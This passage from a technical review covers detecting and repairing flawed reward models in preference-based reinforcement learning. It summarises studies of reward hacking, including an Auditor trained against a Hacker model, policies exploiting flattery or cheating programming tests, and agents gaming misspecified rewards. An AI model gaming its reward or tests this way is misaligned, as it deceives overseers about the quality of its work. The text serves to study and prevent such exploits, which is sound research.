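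A second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the true reward was for staying in the inner one. Samplers rarely visited the outer room, so the data barely constrained its reward, and some reward models gave it very high values by accident. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true rewards near zero. Averaging five reward models reduced the accidental high values, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with or without averaging, so watching them would not have revealed the problem.

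The trial policy should therefore start from scratch or, for text, from the language model as it was before any training on the reward. Several runs with different random seeds are necessary, because one run may miss a high-scoring outcome that another finds. McKinney and colleagues tested only simple tasks with synthetic labels, and they caution that averaging reward models and training the sampler less may not help in larger systems.

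### A failure that rises with success

A trial policy can complete its task more often and still reveal a serious fault in the reward model. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a model that judges success from camera images and a written instruction. As a control, they used the same method to train policies on the simulator's own record of task completion. The table shows how often each policy opened the right drawer and how often it opened another one instead.

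| Training reward | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer scored successful runs above failed ones 85% of the time, but above runs that used the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. Most failed runs made little progress and were easy to recognise, which kept the overall figure high.

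The earlier formula for the best policy under a drift penalty explains why both outcomes increased. It multiplies each outcome's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). Suppose the right drawer scores 0.6, the wrong drawer 0.55 and every other failure 0.1. With β = 0.25, the right drawer rises from 17% to 45% of runs and the wrong drawer from 14% to 30%. The reward model ranks these outcomes correctly, but the wrong drawer still becomes more common because it mostly replaces failures with much lower scores. With β = 0.01, the wrong drawer would fall below 1%. A trial therefore needs the same drift penalty as the planned training run, because a stronger or weaker one can give the opposite result.

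This calculation needs only scored runs from the starting policy, so a developer can do it before training. Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict that training a robot with Robometer would make it stack the wrong cube more often in one of three arrangements. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. Their predictions were right in all nine studies where they tried this method, though someone first has to identify the type of failure.

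### Judging the top-scoring results

People should judge the highest-scoring outcomes mixed in with ordinary ones, without seeing the scores. They should also describe each failure, because a count of successes alone would have made the drawer policy look better.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a language model to find flaws that a reward model may be rewarding. The language model receives groups of responses marked as higher- or lower-scored, and lists flaws that appear only in the higher-scored responses and make them worse for the reader. A judge must be able to check each flaw on a single response, and the language model may return an empty list, which should reduce false alarms.

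Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a detector for reward hacking in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. One language model, the Hacker, learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small network, the Auditor, reads the activations that feed the reward head and estimates whether a response got its score by exploiting the reward model. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor flags it, so it has to find exploits that are harder to detect, and the Auditor then trains on those.

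Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are good, so the researchers select suspicious ones with

S = (1 − C)·G

G measures how far the Hacker response scores above the response people preferred, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures how closely the change in activations from the rejected response to the Hacker response matches the direction of the change from the rejected response to the preferred one. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker responses score 1, 2 and 4, then G = 2. With C = 0.1, S is 1.8, which is suspicious, but with C = 0.9, S is only 0.2.

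The Auditor scored 500 good responses and 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. The reward model gave the two groups almost the same average score, 0.91 for the good responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21, which separated the groups more clearly than GPT-4 did from the text (0.78 and 0.34). The Auditor wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of good responses and missed 5% to 9% of exploits. In another evaluation, it ranked a good response above an exploit only 82% of the time. The error rates above imply at least 85%, so the test set in that evaluation was probably harder.

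An Auditor also works best on tricks like those it has seen. When trained on flattery and tested on length, or the reverse, it ranked about 76% of pairs correctly. Transfer to or from cheating on programming tests gave only 55% to 62%, where chance is 50%. Human review is therefore still needed when the alarm rate is low. After strong optimisation, even a small sample reviewed by people can be very informative. In one analysis, 303 of the 305 responses with rewards above 0.85 in the programming task were exploits, as were 74 of the 106 in the flattery task.

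### How easily an advantage changes sign

A policy learns from each response's advantage, which is its score minus the average score of several responses to the same prompt. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the reward head would have to change to reverse the advantage's sign.

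For a head with weights w, the advantage of response j is A_j = w·(h_j − h̄), where h_j is the response's activations and h̄ is the group's average. Changing the weights by a vector of length ε changes the advantage by at most ε·‖h_j − h̄‖. The smallest change that can reverse the sign is therefore

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

The certified sign-preservation radius, as Ono and colleagues call it, is a response's advantage divided by the distance of its activations from the average. If two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but their activations are 1 and 10 units from the average, their radii are 0.5 and 0.05. A small error in the head could reverse the second response's advantage, so people should check that response first. The calculation takes almost no extra computation because the program already has the activations.

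The radius covers only changes to the head, but it also predicted which signs would stay the same under random changes to the whole reward model (rank correlation 0.72). Responses with larger radii were more likely to have the same sign under a stronger reward model, whose signs the researchers treated as correct. When they reduced or reversed the influence of responses with small radii during training, a small model's summaries beat human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary training. Their method gave the best results in five of six settings.

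The radius can be large even when the sign is wrong. In the earlier confounded example, the fitted weights were +0.4 per kilometre and +0.2 per collision. If two equally long trips differ by one collision, the one with the extra collision has a positive advantage and a radius of 0.2. That is 45% of the length of the weight vector, so the wrong sign looks fairly robust.

### Blaming the reward or the optimiser

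A trial policy may behave badly because training failed to find the good behaviour that the reward model favours. The simplest check is to score the bad policy's outcomes and those of a known good policy from the same starting points. If no good policy exists, human demonstrations or carefully written answers can replace it. The reward model is at fault if the bad outcomes score higher, as with the feeding robot, but if they score lower, the optimiser missed something better, as with HalfCheetah in the same study.

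A predicted reward far above anything achievable under the true reward is also evidence that the reward model is wrong. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports one training run in which this happened while true performance collapsed. By contrast, *EvIL* (2024) describes simulated robots that stopped improving when retrained on rewards learned from demonstrations, and suggests they may have been stuck in a local optimum.

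Comparing a good policy with a bad one does not always reveal a faulty reward. Robometer did not clearly score the wrong drawer above the right one, yet training on it made wrong-drawer runs more common. When the same optimiser trained control policies on true task completion, those runs barely increased, which showed that the reward was responsible. In a simulator that records the true outcome, this control is worth a few extra training runs.

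A search that finds no bad outcomes is harder to interpret, because a stronger optimiser may still find some. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples gives a KL divergence of about 6 from the original policy. In one of Ono and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training improved the true reward until the divergence reached about 100, after which the true reward fell. Best-of-n sampling would need more than 10⁴³ samples to reach that divergence. KL divergence is an imperfect way to compare the two methods, but the gap shows why sampling can't replace training a trial policy. The trial should run at least as long as the planned training, with a policy at least as capable, and the developer has to repeat it after any repair to the reward model.

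## Repairing a failed model and deciding on release

The right repair depends on what caused the failure. A developer can correct a positive collision weight by hand, but if labellers never noticed the collisions, a model trained on the next dataset from the same source will have the same error.

| Cause | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Too few informative pairs | The weight has a wide interval | Collect more comparisons that differ in the attribute |
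| Confounding | Two attributes change together in nearly every pair | Collect comparisons that separate them |
| Wrong labels | People overlooked a harm, or one labeller disagrees with the rest | Ask again about the same pairs |
| Missing attribute | The weight has the wrong sign and a narrow interval | Measure the attribute and refit |
| Data that nobody can collect | Everyone agrees on the direction, but no comparisons test it | Add a constraint |
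| Loopholes in a mostly correct reward | A trial policy finds bad outcomes with high scores | Learn a correction term |
| A bug | The model passes alone but fails inside the training code | Fix the code |

Some of these repairs need no new comparisons. In the earlier example where the colliding trip was usually the punctual one, the fitted collision weight was +0.57. Adding arrival times to the model changes it to −1 using the same comparisons, because in a fifth of them both trips were equally punctual. If half the labellers overlooked collisions, asking them again with each collision marked on the recording should move the weight from −0.47 back towards −1. A constraint adds no information about people's preferences, so it can leave a weight at its bound of zero.

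### Comparisons that separate attributes

In the confounded driving example, one trip in each pair covered 2 km more and had one more collision than the other, and the fitted weights were w₁ = +0.4 per kilometre and w₂ = +0.2 per collision. Suppose the developer adds 40 pairs that differ only by one collision, and people prefer the trip with the extra collision in 11 of them. The collision weight becomes log(11/29) = −0.97, with a 95% interval from −1.66 to −0.28. The old comparisons still constrain the weights to 2w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the weight per kilometre rises to +0.98. Both weights are now close to their true values of +1 and −1.

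Such easy pairs can exaggerate the size of a weight, so harder pairs are a useful check. If the colliding trip covers only 1 km more, people with the true weights choose each trip equally often, so w₁ + w₂ = 0. Combined with the old equation, this also gives weights of +1 and −1. But estimating the collision weight equally precisely takes about three times as many of these harder pairs.

A program can choose the pairs by D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of ΣΔΔᵀ, where Δ lists the differences between two options. The full version also gives more weight to pairs whose outcome is uncertain. For 1,000 confounded pairs, the determinant is 4,000 × 1,000 − 2,000² = 0. Adding 40 more confounded pairs leaves it at zero, but adding 40 collision-only pairs raises it to 160,000. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that collects a batch of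 unlabelled pairs, then uses this criterion to choose which ones people judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cautions that such methods often rely on local approximations of the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are for neural networks.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also favour deliberate data collection, because they think changing a model's architecture can help only to a limited extent. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) advises developers to devote more of the data to the comparisons that matter in use.

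In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) automate the choice for robots that have already learned from demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people. Their program sorts the attributes into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It keeps its estimates for the well-taught attributes, discards those for the poorly taught ones, and holds those for the irrelevant ones near zero. It then asks the person to compare the pairs expected to reduce its uncertainty most, and tells them which attributes to focus on.

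In simulations of a robot arm, this method did up to 30.8% better than standard active learning with few questions. In a user study, the corrected starting estimates and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward. But the method relies on a language model to classify attributes as relevant or irrelevant. If it wrongly labels one irrelevant, the program will hold that attribute's weight near zero and be unlikely to ask about it. Also, people who focus on one attribute and ignore the rest don't reveal how much of the others they would give up for it, so the developer still needs some comparisons that test that tradeoff.

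### Correcting an existing reward

If a reward is mostly right, learning a new one from scratch discards useful information. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the faulty reward and add a learned correction g, a neural network. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
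2. Record runs from this policy and from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few demonstrations.
3. Ask which run is better in pairs with one run from each policy.
4. Refit g to all the comparisons collected so far.

Suppose the original reward gives 3 points to a run with a collision and 2 to a run without one, and a person prefers the run without. The correction can either lower the score of the collision or raise the score of the safe run. The method favours lowering the collision's score, through two penalties:

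loss = preference loss + λ₁·(average of g² over correctly ranked pairs) + λ₂·(average of g² over the preferred runs in all other pairs)

Here g is the total correction to a run, and "correctly ranked" means ranked correctly by the original reward. For each such pair, the average adds g² for both runs. The penalties weaken as correctly ranked pairs accumulate. When the researchers removed the penalties in a small grid world, the reward gave high scores to whatever the mediocre reference policy did, and the new policy copied that behavior instead of exploring.

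They tested the method on four simulated tasks with hand-written rewards:

| Task | Fault in the original reward | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin doses | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
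| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Blocks the on-ramp so that others can't merge | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts dry tomatoes as watered if the agent is at the sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards led to better policies than every alternative in three tasks and matched learning from scratch in traffic control. By the end, the repair method matched or beat all alternatives in every task, and its results were usually more stable. In the tomato task, the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. A reward learned from scratch with 1,800 comparisons gave points for being on any tomato's square, so the agent stayed on one.

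Two rounds still took 722 comparisons in the smaller tasks and 12,482 in the pandemic task. A program generated all the labels from the true reward, and the results are averages over only three random seeds. Many comparisons were probably redundant, since each round paired every recorded run of one policy with every recorded run of the other. So people might need to label fewer, but the experiments don't show how many would be enough.

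A repaired reward can still fail if a policy is trained on it for longer. In the insulin task, performance eventually fell when the researchers trained a policy for much longer than they had during the repair. The repair can also stop too early, because once the new policy beats the reference policy, the comparisons agree with the reward and the correction may stop changing, even if a third kind of behaviour would be better than both. The reference policy doesn't have to be good. A randomly initialised one worked about as well, probably because its behaviour still differed from the faulty policy's.

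### When a repair moves the error

Removing the reward for one attribute can strengthen the policy's reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models in the earlier tests of length and hedging. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

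| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (chance is 0.5) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and its trivia accuracy fell. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have approved the repair. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which shows that the penalty caused the changes. One likely reason is that this reward model already penalised hedging, and the length penalty discouraged it further because hedging takes extra words.

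The experiment used one small policy and one reward model. That reward model had favoured short solutions to mathematics problems in the earlier tests, so it may not have needed a length penalty. Measuring the effect of length first could have avoided the repair.

Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published method for removing length bias. With all prompts pooled, the method reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. But within single prompts, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter responses, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the repair. Best-of-n sampling and policy training both compare responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant measure.

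### What a fixed test set can't distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test distribution can always distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias or overcorrects. This holds even if the test includes the true reward of every response.

Their proof uses three attributes, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy. The true reward is accuracy, the learned reward is the sum of all three, and the repair removes length. In the test data the attributes are uncorrelated, but in the starting language model's responses length may correlate with the other two. If each attribute follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, removing the reward for length changes the trained policy's average of another attribute by −ρ/β, where ρ is that attribute's correlation with length and β is the drift penalty. With β = 1, the same repair can have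 four outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Only the starting language model differs between the four rows. The test data, both rewards and the repair are the same, so every test score is also the same. The definition of substitution covers any change in another irrelevant attribute, so it includes the fall in confidence here. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5, as it did in the experiment, and the proof would still work.

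The theorem proves that misleading cases exist but does not show that they are common. It assumes that the policy is exactly optimal for its reward and drift penalty, that rewards and attributes are bounded, and that no tracked attribute duplicates another. It also assumes that the test responses come from a different distribution than the starting model's. If they come from the starting model and β is known, a developer can estimate the trained policy's averages by weighting each response by exp(r/β). This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes.

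A second theorem shows that developers can identify the outcome of a repair by training one policy on the original reward and another on the repaired one, then comparing the policies' true quality and their averages on every tracked attribute. This comparison requires a trustworthy measure of quality and can't detect a shift to an attribute that nobody tracks. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two starting models from different lineages, and tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user.

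They also recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after the repair. A repair that halves every score leaves ranking accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the drift penalty. If quality falls after the repair, the developer can try applying it at several fractions of its full strength. If some fraction improves quality, the full repair was too strong. If none does, the attribute probably contained useful information.

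Many of the 30 published repairs surveyed may work, but none came with the evidence needed to show it. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only in new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. For another 12, the papers reported better policies but did not track the other attributes as the theorem requires. The papers on the remaining 13 did not measure the policy's true quality.

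### Release criteria

The following rules are the author's proposal, not an established standard. They are stricter for attributes that describe serious harms, such as collisions or dangerous medical advice. The developer should classify the attributes before seeing any results.

| Finding | Serious harm | Other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed wrong sign | Blocks release | Needs a written justification |
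| An exchange rate that every group rejects | Blocks release | Needs a written justification |
| An exchange rate that some groups accept and others reject | Needs a written justification | Needs a written justification |
| Too few informative pairs to determine the sign | Blocks release | Needs a written justification |
| A trial policy that makes the outcome worse than its starting policy did | Blocks release | Needs a written justification |
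| Scores with reversed signs reaching the optimiser | Blocks release | Blocks release |

A justification should give evidence beyond high accuracy, explain why the fault is acceptable in the intended use, and name the person who accepted it.

Blocking a release for lack of data is reasonable even though serious harms are rare in most datasets, because a small number of targeted pairs can fill the gap. In the driving example, 40 pairs were enough to determine the sign of the collision weight. If the developer also requires the weight to be at least as strong as −0.5, about 80 pairs would typically be enough for the 95% interval to exclude weaker values. If nobody can collect such pairs, a separate rule that prevents the harm regardless of the reward, like the braking rule for the side-by-side chairs, could justify releasing the model anyway.

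### False alarms across hundreds of checks

Suppose a developer runs 300 statistical checks on a sound model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. On average, 15 checks will fail. Blocking release over any failure would stop almost every model, but dismissing all failures as chance would let real errors through.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of checks, so each check has only a 0.017% chance of a false alarm. But it misses many real faults. If a wrong-signed weight is truly three standard errors from zero, a single check at the 5% level detects it 91% of the time, and a check at the corrected level detects it only 28% of the time.

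The author proposes testing in two stages. The developer runs all 300 checks at the 5% level, then repeats only the failed checks on new data, with four times as many pairs and a 0.3% chance of a false alarm per check. A sound model then has less than a 5% chance of any confirmed failure, while the procedure still finds the wrong-signed weight about 91% of the time. For serious harms, the developer can also flag failures more readily in the first stage, since a false alarm there only requires some extra labelling.

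Lamparth and colleagues also accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer relocated biases. They ignore changes within the margin of error but do not correct for tracking several attributes at once. With three independent attributes, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%.

Dominance tests don't need this correction, since a single confirmed failure already proves an error on that pair.

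### What to rerun after a change

Refitting a reward model can change every weight, so the developer should rerun every check, including those that passed before, after any change to the comparisons, labels, attributes or constraints. In the driving example, adding collision-only pairs also more than doubled the weight per kilometre, which could push the exchange rate between distance and travel time out of its acceptable range.

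Some changes require a new trial policy even if the reward model stays the same. These include a different starting language model, a change to the drift penalty or the scale of the scores, and a longer training run. The starting model was the only difference between the four outcomes in the proof, and longer training eventually harmed the insulin policy. After any change to the training code, the developer should also repeat the test for reversed signs.

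Repeated repairs also make the tests less reliable. If a developer adds every failed pair to the training data and then tests on the same pairs, the model can pass by memorising them. The author therefore proposes keeping a separate set of pairs, written by people who did not work on the repair, for the final decision. If the model fails on that set, those pairs can go into the training data, but the next candidate then needs a new set.
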